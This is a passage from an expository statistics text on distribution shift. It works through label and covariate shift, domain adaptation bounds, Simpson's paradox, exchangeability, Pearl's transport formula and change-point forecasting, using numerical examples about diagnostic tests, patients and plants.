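The prevalence estimate is unstable when the classifier is weak. The estimate is (positive rate − 0.1)/0.7, where 0.7 is the difference between the positive rates of diseased and healthy people. With 1,000 target patients, the positive rate of 13.5% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which gives the prevalence a standard error of about 1.5 points. A 95% interval for the prevalence runs from about 2% to 8%, so the probability of disease after a positive result could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.41. If the two positive rates differed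 by only 0.05, a one-point error in the observed rate would become a 20-point error in the prevalence. If they were equal, no estimate would be possible. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* gives the general condition for the problem to have a definite answer. The feature distributions of the classes must be linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted combination of the others.

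The other method, which Marco Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, is a form of expectation-maximisation. It works with the model's probabilities:

1. Start with the source class shares.
2. Correct each target unit's probabilities to the current shares, using the formula above.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

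In the example, step 2 changes nothing in the first round because the starting shares are the source's. The average in step 3 is then 13.6%, the same as the covariate-shift answer. The next two rounds give 10.4% and 8.7%. After ten rounds the estimate is 5.5%, and further rounds bring it closer to 5%.

Expectation-maximisation makes better use of a classifier's probabilities than a method that counts only predicted classes, but it relies on those probabilities being accurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes this as arguably a fundamental assumption of every method that estimates class shares from a classifier's probabilities. If an overconfident model gives a probability of 0.80 after a positive result instead of 0.67, expectation-maximisation estimates a prevalence of about 12%, even though label shift holds exactly and the true prevalence is 5%. Inverting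 the confusion matrix would still give 5%.

### When the assumption is only roughly true

Textbooks often define sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) argues that this assumes test results are independent of all patient characteristics except disease status. Earlier researchers had questioned this assumption for exercise electrocardiography and tests of coronary disease. If sensitivity and specificity vary with a characteristic such as age, and the target patients are older, label shift may hold only approximately.

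A small change in specificity can matter a great deal when the disease is rare. Suppose prevalence in the target population is 5%, but specificity is 0.88 there instead of 0.90. The positive rate is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.95 = 15.4%. A doctor who still assumes a specificity of 0.90 estimates the prevalence at (0.154 − 0.1)/0.7 = 7.7%. She then puts the probability of disease after a positive result at 0.40, when it is 0.26. A small violation of the covariate shift assumption causes a less serious error. If the probability of disease after a negative result were two points higher than in the source, a doctor relying on that assumption would misestimate the prevalence by 0.865 × 2, or about 1.7 points.

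*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) replaces the single solution of the confusion-matrix equations with a confidence region for the class ratios. In a simulation with five classes, the share of one class fell from 35% to 1%. As long as label shift held, all the methods compared produced prediction sets that contained the true class about 90% of the time, as intended. The experimenters then increased the variance of the features within every class by 20%. The equations no longer hold exactly after this change, so neither the estimate nor the confidence region has a guarantee. The paper therefore treats the result as an observation about one design, since it cannot show that the methods are valid in general.

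The maximum-likelihood approach, which expectation-maximisation carries out, has some theoretical support. Experimenters had already found it robust in practice, and *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* helps explain why. But robustness to a small departure from label shift would not help in a target population where covariate shift holds instead. The corrected probability of 0.30 would still be less than half the true 0.67.

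Other researchers have weakened the assumption. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) discusses a generalised version in which only some function of the features needs to keep its distribution within each class. The paper's own method combines several source populations and allows a fraction of them to be arbitrarily corrupted. Both approaches tolerate more kinds of change, but users must still assume that a suitable function exists in the first case, or that most of the sources are sound in the second.

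Heiser and colleagues adjust a model's predictions so that their average matches the known class shares of the target population. They prove that this reduces the loss on the target units under any kind of shift, if the shares are exact and the adjustment suits the measure of loss. In their experiments, the adjustment often helped even when the shares were approximate, depending on how precise the shares were and how large the shift was.

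An adjustment can lower a model's loss and still leave its individual probabilities wrong. Suppose label shift holds and the prevalence is known to be 5%. The source model's predictions average 13.6%, so a simple adjustment subtracts 8.6 percentage points from each. This reduces the mean squared error, but it changes the probability after a positive result from 0.67 to 0.58, when the correct value is 0.30, and the probability after a negative result from 0.053 to a negative number. Multiplying the class probabilities by constants and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the correct answer here, because Bayes's formula has the same form.

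### A bound on the target error

Covariate shift and label shift are both exact claims about what stays the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one can say about a classifier's target error without either of them. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of classifier h in the source and target populations. For every h in H,

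ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ

D measures how much the two feature distributions differ. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and D is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. λ is the smallest value of ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) that any single classifier h* in H can achieve. It is small if some classifier works well in both populations, even if training on the source would not produce it.

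If h is wrong about a target unit, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target. This rate exceeds the rate in the source by at most D. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

D is more practical than total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability for any event. Total variation cannot be estimated reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences that no classifier in H could detect. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate D if H is not too complex. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to calculate a distance of this kind from the errors of a classifier trained to tell source units from target units.

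λ is different, because it includes a target error and therefore depends on target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place. In the example of the test, take H to be the four possible rules: diagnose everyone, nobody, those who test positive, or those who test negative. For the rule that follows the test, the source error is 12%. D is the difference in positive rates, 10.5 points. λ is 21.1% under covariate shift and 22.5% under label shift, so the bounds are 43.6% and 45%. The true errors are 9.1% and 10.5%, so the bound is very loose here. If everyone in the target who tests positive were healthy and everyone who tests negative were ill, the source error and D would be the same, but λ would be 88% and the rule would always be wrong.

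Ben-David and colleagues tested the ideas behind the bound with a linear classifier that labelled Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The target was clothing reviews, and the sources were reviews of other products, such as books and DVDs. Sources that were easier to tell apart from the clothing reviews gave higher target errors, in line with the theory. The researchers ignored λ because they judged it negligible for this task. That is plausible, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same for most products, but the judgement relies on knowledge of language. They also did not intend the bound to predict the size of the error, and for books and DVDs the distance term alone was above one half.

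The bound has also inspired a training method in which a network learns features that are useful for its task but do not reveal which population a unit came from. This reduces D, but it can increase λ. Suppose the prevalence is 20% in the source and 5% in the target, and the features end up with the same distribution in both. Any classifier that uses them diagnoses the same share of people in each population, so its error rates in the two populations must add up to at least 15%. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise warns that a unit's population may carry information about its label.

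### Why more unlabelled data may not be enough

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined whether combinations of three common assumptions could guarantee success without target labels. The assumptions are that the feature distributions are similar, that some classifier in H has low error in both populations, and that covariate shift holds. They proved that covariate shift and only one of the other two are not enough, whatever the algorithm.

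Suppose first that the feature distributions are not similar: all source patients are under 60 and healthy, and all target patients are over 60. The rules "nobody is ill" and "everyone over 60 is ill" both fit the source perfectly, and either could fit the target perfectly too. Covariate shift holds either way because no age group occurs in both populations. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

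Feature distributions can also be similar when no classifier in H works in both populations. For example, one clinic might round blood pressure readings to even numbers and another to odd ones, while H contains only rules that diagnose disease above some threshold. Any such rule would diagnose disease in nearly the same share of patients at each clinic. If all patients with even readings are ill and all those with odd readings are healthy, covariate shift holds, since each reading always has the same outcome. But a threshold that correctly diagnoses every patient at the first clinic would misdiagnose everyone at the second.

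Ben David and colleagues also proved that importance weighting can greatly improve learning on one task and badly damage it on another, even though the available data look the same for both. For example, a hospital might have to treat everybody or nobody. In the source, 70% of patients are young, and 30% of the young and 90% of the old are ill. Overall, 48% are ill, so treating nobody is slightly better. In the target, 70% of patients are old, and weighting the source data to match gives an estimate that 72% are ill. If the risk at each age has stayed the same, weighting rightly leads the hospital to treat everybody, which cuts its error from 72% to 28%. If a vaccine has since cut the share of ill patients to 20%, switching to treating everybody raises the error from 20% to 80%. In this example, covariate shift holds only in the first case, but the hospital can't tell which case it is in.

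The difficulty remains under much stronger assumptions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem by Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner for problems where D is zero, some classifier in H makes no errors in the target, and the source covers the target well. Even then, the number of cases a learner needs grows without limit with the number of possible inputs.

A simple example shows why. There are a million possible inputs, half with label 1 and half with label 0. The source contains all of them equally often, and the target contains only those of one class. The learner doesn't know which class, and only has to choose between "always 1" and "always 0". A single input that appeared in both samples would be enough, because its source label would reveal the target's class. But with 100 cases from each population, the expected number of such matches is 0.01. The samples would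 need about 1,000 cases each for the expected number to reach one.

The same example suggests why unlabelled target data can still be valuable. With 100 labelled source cases and 10,000 unlabelled target cases, the learner can again expect about one match. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that in some settings most of the required cases can be unlabelled target cases. The labelled source sample then doesn't need to be larger than in ordinary learning. These results assume that features and labels are related in the same way in both populations, which unlabelled data cannot establish.

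### What a few labelled target cases change

Labels from the target population can distinguish between the two assumptions, which test results alone cannot do, however many there are. Suppose the doctor checks ten randomly chosen target patients who tested positive and finds that three have the disease. This is about 16 times as probable under label shift, where a patient who tests positive has a 0.30 chance of disease, as under covariate shift, where the chance is 0.67. If she gave the two assumptions equal probability beforehand, she now gives label shift about 94%. It makes sense to check patients who tested positive because the assumptions differ less about those who tested negative. Among 100 patients who test negative, label shift implies about one case and covariate shift about five.

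She could also drop both assumptions. Using a uniform prior and only the ten target patients, she would calculate the predictive probability of disease after a positive result as (3 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.33. This estimate is rough, but it would still be reasonable if neither covariate shift nor label shift held. But if she considers only those two possibilities, she can never predict less than 0.30, even if the true figure is 0.10.

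For images or text, where such counting is impossible, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to minimise a weighted combination of its target and source errors,

α × (error on labelled target cases) + (1 − α) × (error on labelled source cases)

A larger α makes the training data more relevant but puts more weight on fewer cases. With 100 target cases, 10,000 source cases and α = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 396. In their theory, the best α depends on the numbers of target and source cases, the complexity of H, and a total divergence A, which combines D, its estimation error and λ.

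According to the theory, it is best to use only target data once there are at least d/A² labelled target cases, where d measures the complexity of H. For the product reviews, d was 1,601 and the researchers used 0.715 for A, so the threshold is about 3,130 labelled cases. Beyond that point, even an unlimited supply of source data would make the bound worse, because the source's bias does not shrink as its sample grows. If the populations were half as far apart, the threshold would be four times as high. The exact number is only a rough guide, because it comes from minimising an approximate bound that is far from the actual error. But in the experiments, the α that minimised the bound also gave low test errors, and with enough labelled clothing reviews it was best to ignore the other products.

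## What can justify the judgement of exchangeability

Labelled cases from the target population show what has stayed the same there, but people often have to decide without any. A doctor choosing a treatment has not yet seen its result in the new patient, and nobody will ever see what the other choice would have done for that patient. She must defend her judgement of exchangeability in some other way. Lindley and Novick's examples of patients and plants show that this defence needs more than the numbers, which are the same in both examples even though the right decisions are opposite.

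| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Lindley and Novick suggest that it may have arisen here because the doctor distrusted the treatment and hesitated to give it to women, who recovered less often anyway. Reversals are uncommon but not extremely rare. In *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024) drew the probabilities for three yes/no quantities at random and found a reversal in about 4.3% of draws. A uniform distribution gives about 1.7%.

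### Identical numbers, opposite advice

For a treated patient whose sex is unknown, the probability of recovery is

P(recovery | treatment) = 0.6 × P(man | treatment) + 0.2 × P(woman | treatment)

In the records, 75% of the treated patients were men, which gives a predicted recovery rate of 50% with treatment. That figure is correct for an insurer who learns only that the same doctor has treated one more patient in his usual way, because the treatment is then evidence that the patient is probably a man. A doctor who is still choosing the treatment learns nothing about the patient's sex from her own choice. (Lindley and Novick admit that an unknown sex is odd, and suggest thinking of a genetic type that is hard to determine.) If half the target population is male, men and women count equally in both predictions, and the predicted recovery rate is 40% with treatment and 50% without it. The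 80 patients in the records were also half men and half women, so the drop from 50% to 40% with treatment comes entirely from the new way of choosing who gets treated. With any other share of men in the target population, the treatment would still be 10 points worse.

In the plant example, the white variety replaces the treatment and height replaces sex. Sowing white seed does make plants more likely to grow tall. Three quarters of a farmer's white plants will grow tall, as before, so 0.75 is still the right weight and the overall high-yield rates apply.

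The farmer seems to violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that if one act is better when A is true and also when A is false, it is better for someone who does not know whether A is true. Black plants do better among the tall and among the short, yet she sows white. Lindley and Novick answer that the principle applies only when the choice is still open once A is known, and a plant's variety is already fixed by the time it is tall. They add, following the psychometrician Frederic Lord, that the records contain no information about white plants that someone has made to grow tall.

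### Does the judgement rely on causes?

Lindley and Novick say the doctor's judgement expresses her belief that treatment and sex cause the recovery rate, but they did not build on this idea because they lacked a good definition of "cause". The statistician Donald Rubin had defined a treatment's effect as the difference between a unit's two potential outcomes, with and without the treatment. Testing a claim about such an effect requires similar units, some treated and some not, and exchangeability is one way to define "similar". If so, exchangeability is a more basic concept than causation and may help to clarify it.

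Judea Pearl drew the opposite conclusion. He writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone sets X to x, and distinguishes it from P(y | x), the probability of y among units where X happened to be x. Applied to the two examples, his argument is:

1. To choose between treatments, the doctor needs P(recovery | do(treatment)), and the farmer needs the same kind of probability for each variety.
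2. The joint distribution of the three recorded quantities is the same for patients and plants, but this probability is 0.40 for the treatment and 0.50 for the white variety.
3. The joint distribution therefore cannot supply it, and anyone who gets both answers right has added causal knowledge.

In a later article on the paradox, Pearl counts Lindley and Novick's paper as one of only two in the statistical literature to connect the reversal with causation, and notes that they considered using causal language but chose not to.

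In an exchange of letters, Pearl insisted that the order of events cannot replace knowledge of causes when choosing what to adjust for. Suppose some patients had a scan before treatment, either because their doctor likes to intervene or because they were frail. Doctors who like to intervene also treat more often, and frail patients recover less often, but frailty has no influence on who gets treated. A comparison of all treated with all untreated patients is then fair. Among the scanned patients, however, those whose doctors rarely intervene mostly had the scan because they were frail, so the untreated are frailer than the treated and the treatment looks better than it is. Adjusting for the scan therefore creates a bias, even though the scan, like sex, came before treatment.

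Lindley first replied, in *On causality and decision trees* (2000), that a decision needs only joint distributions and the values of the outcomes. He allowed that causation may enter when someone uses data to assess those probabilities. He and Novick had relied on exchangeability for that step, and he said Pearl's concept could conveniently replace it. Pearl answered that he would not quarrel over whether to call the extra ingredient "causal" information or "exchangeability". In a second letter, *On causality and decision trees (cont.)* (2000), Lindley accepted Pearl's point about decision trees, which he said he had not appreciated before. But he did not see how causality completely settles where the probabilities come from, and added that exchangeability does not either.

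Both parts of Lindley's answer seem right. Pearl's second premise is hard to deny, since the two tables are identical. But knowing that height results from variety does not establish that next year's plants will respond as this year's did. That requires a further judgement about the new plants, whatever we call it.

Saarela and colleagues consider exchangeability enough for causal inference. They prefer not to enter the debate, and point out that Lindley and Novick never attempted a complete theory of causal reasoning. But they accept that in observational studies, people often have to decide from prior information alone which features to include before judging patients exchangeable. Their account therefore still requires causal knowledge, as part of that prior information.

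Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, defend what they call a minority view, that the reversal surprises people because it violates a principle that has nothing to do with causes. They still agree that the choice between the overall and the separate rates can depend on information from outside the tables, or on the question someone wants to answer.

The causal knowledge may be doubtful too. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan object that a plant's colour hardly causes its height, and that its genotype more plausibly influences both. They prove that if a common cause with two possible values accounts for the association, a comparison that holds the cause fixed favours the same option as the comparison within groups, which for the plants is the black variety. If the cause has three or more values, the comparison can favour either option. But a farmer who buys white seed gets the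 white variety's genotype along with its colour, so the overall rates are still the right ones for her choice. The objection would matter to a breeder who could change a plant's colour without changing the rest of its genotype.

### Inside a study and outside it

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) considers a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take two aspirins. He has data on other people, some of whom took aspirin. Dawid asks him to imagine that all of them had taken it, and then that none had. If he would judge their results exchangeable in both cases, the group has internal exchangeability. If the judgement still holds when he includes himself, there is also external exchangeability, and the data might help him decide.

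Ignorance can support a judgement of exchangeability. Evening headaches may last longer than morning ones, but someone who does not know who had which kind has no reason to distinguish between the people in his predictions. If he suspects that aspirin went mainly to those with evening headaches, however, learning that a person was selected for aspirin would lead him to expect a longer headache, whatever that person took. To use the two groups' results directly, he needs the condition Dawid calls ignorability, which means that once he knows which treatment a person received, learning which one the person was selected for does not change his prediction. He cannot test this condition with the data, because everyone selected for aspirin took it and nobody else did.

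Randomisation provides an argument for ignorability, since a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's headache. Lindley and Novick consider it useful but not strictly necessary. A researcher could instead allocate treatments by careful thought, if she were satisfied that the groups did not differ in any important way. But a random device also convinces other people. Lindley and Novick note that scientists still inspect a random allocation, and would draw again if one treatment fell all along the diagonal of a field experiment.

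But a coin toss determines only which participants get the treatment and has no influence on who takes part. Suppose that, unlike in Lindley and Novick's data, 60% of men and 40% of women recover with a treatment, and 70% of men and 30% of women recover without it. In a large randomised trial where a quarter of the participants are men, 45% recover with the treatment and 40% without, so the correct conclusion is that it helps the people enrolled, on average. In a hospital where three quarters of the patients are men, the rates are 55% with the treatment and 60% without, so treating everyone there would do harm. Dawid's example is an aspirin trial restricted to men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches, whose results may be of little use to a woman of 20 with a severe one. He considers arguments for applying results outside a study generally somewhat speculative and hard to support with evidence.

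External exchangeability also depends on the comparison a person chooses. The man with the headache could compare himself with other people, or today's headache with his own earlier ones. Both judgements may be reasonable yet lead to different probabilities. Dawid concludes that there is no objective distribution for the man to discover.

Some decisions don't require full external exchangeability. Dawid grants that carrying over the average effect of a treatment may be enough. In Lindley and Novick's data, the recovery rates with and without treatment depend on the share of men, but they always differ by 10 points, so a doctor could rely on the difference without knowing that share. In the trial above, however, the difference changes sign.

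### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

In 2011, Pearl and Elias Bareinboim proposed a way to work out what carries over from one population to another. The method starts with a causal graph that both populations share. For the patients, arrows run from sex to treatment, from sex to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. One then makes a selection diagram by adding a square node, S, with an arrow to every quantity that may arise differently in the two populations. Leaving out the arrow from S to recovery, for instance, amounts to claiming that patients of the same sex who get the same treatment recover equally often in both places.

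Suppose the populations differ only in their share of men, so that S points to sex. Write P for the source and P* for the target, with r for recovery, t for the treatment and m for sex. By the rules of probability,

P*(r | do(t)) = Σₘ P*(r | do(t), m) P*(m | do(t))

Giving someone a treatment does not change that person's sex, so the last factor is P*(m). Once sex and treatment are fixed, S has no remaining route to recovery, so P*(r | do(t), m) equals P(r | do(t), m). Substituting both gives the transport formula:

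P*(r | do(t)) = Σₘ P(r | do(t), m) P*(m)

The first factor comes from the source and the second from the target. A randomised trial estimates the first factor directly, but with ordinary records one has to use P(r | t, m) instead, which is correct if sex is the only thing that influences both treatment and recovery. For Lindley and Novick's patients and a target that is half male, the formula gives the 40% and 50% calculated earlier. For the trial, it gives the correct 55% and 60%.

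Other diagrams require different calculations. If S points only to treatment, because doctors in the two places have different prescribing habits, the effect of deliberately choosing a treatment is the same in both places and needs no correction. If S points directly to recovery, perhaps because the target hospital has better nursing, the source rates do not apply there, even for patients of the same sex. The same reasoning applies to plain predictions. In the two-city test, the disease causes the test result, so an arrow from S to the disease alone implies label shift.

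For the plants, S might point to height, because a new field has poorer soil that stunts them. The farmer then has to weight by how often each variety grows tall in the new field:

P*(high yield | do(variety)) = Σₕ P(high yield | do(variety), h) P*(h | do(variety))

where h is tall or short. Suppose 40% of white plants and 20% of black plants grow tall there. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36% for white and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38% for black. She should now prefer black, although neither variety's yield at a given height has changed.

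This calculation fails if something unmeasured affects both height and yield. Damp patches, for example, might make plants taller and more productive. A plant that grows tall despite being in the poorer field is more likely to be on a damp patch, so tall plants there would yield more than tall plants of the same variety did in the old field. The farmer would have to measure dampness as well.

Gelman (2019), in *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, objects to Pearl's claim that such problems would once have appeared hopeless. Statisticians already had regression with interactions, multilevel models, and poststratification, which reweights group averages to the shares in a target population. His objection has merit, since for the patients the transport formula is the same calculation as poststratification. The diagram adds a test of which groups to use, given the assumed causes. By this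 test, weighting by sex is acceptable, height requires a different weight, and adjusting for the scan should be avoided.

### What data can test

Pearl pointed out to Lindley that P(y | do(x)) is never less than the joint probability of x and y. A patient who received the treatment and recovered would also have recovered if everyone had received it. In the records, 20 of the 80 patients were treated and recovered, so at least 25% would have recovered if all had been treated. Another 20 were treated and did not recover, so the figure is at most 75%. The same reasoning puts recovery without treatment between 20% and 70%. Without further assumptions, treating everyone could be anything from 45 percentage points worse to 55 better than treating no one. The range would be the same with a million patients in the same proportions, and splitting them by sex would not narrow it.

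We also cannot tell from the recorded quantities which causal story is true. As Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan note, the graph for the patients and the graph for the plants allow the same joint distributions, so any table that fits one also fits the other. Some graphs with missing arrows imply that certain quantities are independent, and data can refute those graphs. Data can also expose an unequal comparison, such as one where 75% of the treated and 25% of the untreated are men, but only for recorded features.

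A target hospital that has never used the treatment can test part of the transport formula. If S does not point to recovery, about 70% of its untreated men should recover. If only 50 of 100 recover, the shortfall is more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation and the diagram needs another arrow. If 70 recover, the source rate for untreated men looks sound. The 60% for treated men would still be untested, because the drug might interact with something common only at the new hospital, such as another medicine. Until someone there tries the treatment, support for the 60% has to come from knowledge of how the drug works.

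## Why exchangeable beliefs cannot foresee a change in the population

Knowing how a disease or a drug works can give someone a reason to expect a population to change. Past records alone cannot give that reason to a person who judges past and future units exchangeable, because her judgement has already excluded a lasting change. For an unlimited sequence of yes/no units, the argument has five steps:

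1. Every future unit has the same predictive probability. Swapping unit n + 1 with unit n + k leaves the joint probability unchanged, so P(Yₙ₊ₖ = 1 | data) = P(Yₙ₊₁ = 1 | data) for every k.
2. The order of the data makes no difference to this probability.
3. If past and future units each formed an unlimited sequence, their long-run frequencies would agree with probability one, because de Finetti's theorem gives all of them the same θ.
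4. After a lasting change the two frequencies would differ, so she gives such a change probability zero in advance.
5. No data can raise that probability. By Bayes's theorem, P(change | data) = P(change and data)/P(data), and the numerator is zero.

This conclusion is about her beliefs, and the population may still change. The theorem that justifies her use of past frequencies also rules out such a change under her beliefs. Fortini and Petrone explain that her predictive probabilities and the observed frequencies converge to the same limit with probability one. De Finetti used this result to show why a researcher may take the frequency in a long record as the probability for later units.

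The constraint is nearly as strict for long finite records. Given θ, the frequencies in two separate blocks of n units differ by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−nε²). This bound does not depend on θ, so it holds for any prior. A person who judges an unlimited stream of patients exchangeable must therefore believe, before seeing any records, that the probability of the rates among this year's 10,000 patients and next year's 10,000 differing by five percentage points or more is at most about 3 in 100 billion. Few people who train a model on last year's patients would bet at those odds that the rates will stay that close.

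### Fifty zeros, then fifty ones

Suppose the first 50 units are all zeros and the next 50 are all ones. With a uniform prior, the probability that unit 101 is a one is (50 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 0.5. The probability is the same for unit 1,000, and it would be the same if the 100 results had come in any other order. This sequence had a prior probability of about 1 in 10³¹, but so did every other sequence with 50 ones, so the pattern gives someone with exchangeable beliefs no reason to change their mind.

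Someone who used only the last 50 units would predict 51/52, or 0.98. The two predictions differ even more for several units together. The probability that the next ten units are all ones is 84% using only the last 50, but 0.15% under exchangeability. *Exchangeable beliefs* suggests a useful way to check whether to accept exchangeability, by asking how upset one would be if an accident destroyed the original order of the units. Most people would be very upset in this case.

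She does adapt if the ones continue, since each raises the count. But she needs another 408 ones in a row before her prediction reaches 0.90.

A forecaster with exchangeable beliefs can be unsure of the frequency and expect her prediction to change, but she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average. After 30 positives in 100 units, her prediction is 31/102, or 0.304. It will rise to 0.311 if the next unit is positive and fall to 0.301 if it is negative, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 31/102. Fortini and Petrone point out that this property is weaker than exchangeability but still enough for her predictions to converge.

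Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic View on Predictive Constructions for Bayesian Learning*, separate the two ingredients of exchangeability. One is stationarity, which means that a run of consecutive units has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. The other is that, given the units seen so far, all future units have the same distribution. A person can drop stationarity and keep the second condition, as in exponential smoothing, where older units count for less. If p₀ is her initial probability of a one, her prediction after n units is

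pₙ = qⁿp₀ + (1 − q) Σ qⁿ⁻ⁱ yᵢ

where q is between 0 and 1 and the sum runs over the n observed units. With q = 0.9, she predicts 0.995 after 50 zeros and then 50 ones, and 0.005 if the ones came first. This rule reacts quickly to a change, but it cannot foresee one, because unit 1,000 still gets the same probability as unit 101.

Exponential smoothing also implies odd beliefs if taken literally. With q = 0.9, each new unit moves the prediction by a tenth of the prediction's error, so the prediction can settle only at 0 or 1. Berti and colleagues note that predictions of this kind must settle with probability one. A forecaster who took the method literally would therefore have to be certain that the units will eventually be all ones or all zeros. Most users of exponential smoothing presumably don't believe this and treat the method as a convenient tool.

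### Separate frequencies for before and after

A person who suspects a change can judge the units only partially exchangeable, with a long-run frequency of θ before a certain date and φ after it. A difference between the two then no longer has probability zero. But unlimited data from before the date would only tell her θ. Her prediction for the first unit after it would be

P(Y = 1 | θ) = ∫ φ dπ(φ | θ)

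where π(φ | θ) is what her prior implies about φ once she knows θ. The earlier data play no further part.

In the earlier example, three people who disagreed about how closely group B resembles group A predicted 0.50, 0.61 and 0.69 for the next unit in B after seeing 10 units from A. If they had unlimited data from A and knew that its frequency was 0.7, they would predict 0.50, 0.62 and 0.70. The extra data would change each prediction by at most one percentage point and would not bring the predictions closer together.

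De Finetti regarded such disagreement as unavoidable. Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, quotes him as writing that "discordant opinions are always legitimate", although rich enough experience often brings people close to agreement. But to come close to agreement about a future period, people would need experience of that period.

### What a known total can do

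The argument assumes an unlimited sequence and can fail for a finite one. Suppose someone draws 30 cards from a shuffled deck of 52, of which 26 are red, and 20 of the 30 are red. Only 6 of the remaining 22 can be red, so she correctly forecasts a frequency of 27% for the rest, although the frequency so far is 67%. The cards are still exchangeable for her, so the order of the 30 makes no difference and each of the remaining 22 has the same probability of being red, but the frequencies before and after no longer have to agree.

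The small number of cards does not explain this on its own, because the forecast depends on what she knew about the total.

| Belief about the 52 cards before the draw | Expected red cards among the remaining 22 | Probability that the next card is red |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 26 are red | 6 | 0.27 |
| A fair coin toss decided each card's colour | 11 | 0.50 |
| Every number of red cards from 0 to 52 is equally probable | 14.4 | 0.66 |

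All three beliefs are exchangeable. Under the third, she assigns a probability of 21/32 to the next card being red, the same probability the rule for an unlimited sequence gives. She forecasts a reversal only under the first, because each red card she draws leaves fewer red cards in the deck.

This effect weakens as the population grows. The correlation between any two of N exchangeable units can't be lower than −1/(N − 1), and the cards are at this limit when their total is known. The limit is about −0.02 for 52 cards and about −0.000001 for a million. In an unlimited exchangeable sequence, the correlation can't be negative.

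A known total can still have a large effect in a big population if most of the units have been seen. Hill imagines weighing all but one of 100,000 adult male emperor penguins. Someone who knew the exact average weight of all 100,000 could calculate the last penguin's weight. Similarly, if a reliable register shows that exactly 1,000 of a region's 100,000 residents have a disease, and doctors find 600 cases among the first 50,000 they examine, the other 50,000 must include 400.

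In each example, the total already includes the units still to be predicted. A hospital that knows 5% of last year's patients had a disease has no total that includes next year's patients. If a health authority announced in advance the combined number of cases for the two years, the forecast would come from that announcement.

### Time as a feature

Few people who expect a population to change would judge its units exchangeable. They would try to account for the change in their beliefs, most simply by adding the date to the features. Units then need to be exchangeable only given their date, and each date can have its own frequency. But a future date has no data, so without some assumption that links it to earlier dates, they again have two groups and an unknown φ.

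Ordinary models make that link through their form. Suppose the share of positives in five successive years is 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 18%, and each year has so many units that sampling error is negligible. A straight line fits these figures exactly. A logistic curve, which is a straight line on the log-odds scale, fits them to within 0.3 percentage points. A decision tree can also fit them exactly by splitting the data by year, but it predicts 18% for every later year.

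| Model | Year 6 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 18% | 18% |
| Straight line | 20% | 38% |
| Logistic curve | 21% | 55% |

The models differ little where there are data, but by up to 37 points ten years later. Data on more patients from the first five years could distinguish the line from the logistic curve, which fits slightly worse, but would still not show which pattern will hold in year 15.

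Features other than the date can be more useful if a forecaster knows how they will change. Suppose a disease affects 2% of people under 60 and 10% of older people, and the share of older people is due to rise from 20% to 40%. If the risk in each age group stays the same, the overall rate will rise from 3.6% to 5.2%. The forecaster can predict this change, but her forecast relies on a population projection for the ages and assumes exchangeability within each age group, so she could not foresee a change in the risk at a given age.

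*Inference about frequencies* calls a prior open-minded if it gives no frequency zero belief. Such a prior still does not cover every possibility, because it spreads belief only over constant frequencies. To allow for a change, a person has to put some probability on sequences whose frequency changes.

### Change points

Suppose she gives a 50% probability to no change among the first 100 units and 50% to exactly one. If there is a change, it is equally likely to fall at any of the 99 places between two units, and she has separate uniform priors for the frequencies before and after it. She then sees the 50 zeros followed by 50 ones.

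A uniform prior gives 50 zeros in a row a probability of 1/51, and 50 ones in a row the same. If the change came between units 50 and 51, the data had a probability of 1/51 × 1/51, or about 1 in 2,600. If there was no change, the probability was about 1 in 10³¹. After seeing the data, she is practically certain that there was a change and 96% sure that it came between those two units. She now predicts 0.98 for the next unit, whereas exchangeable beliefs gave 0.50.

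She has recognised a change that already happened, which is a real improvement. To forecast the next one, she also needs a probability h that a change comes just before any given new unit, and an average frequency m that she expects after it. Her probability that the kth new unit is a one is then

(1 − h)ᵏ × 0.98 + (1 − (1 − h)ᵏ) × m

| h | m | First new unit | Hundredth new unit |
|---|---|---|---|
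| 0 | none needed | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

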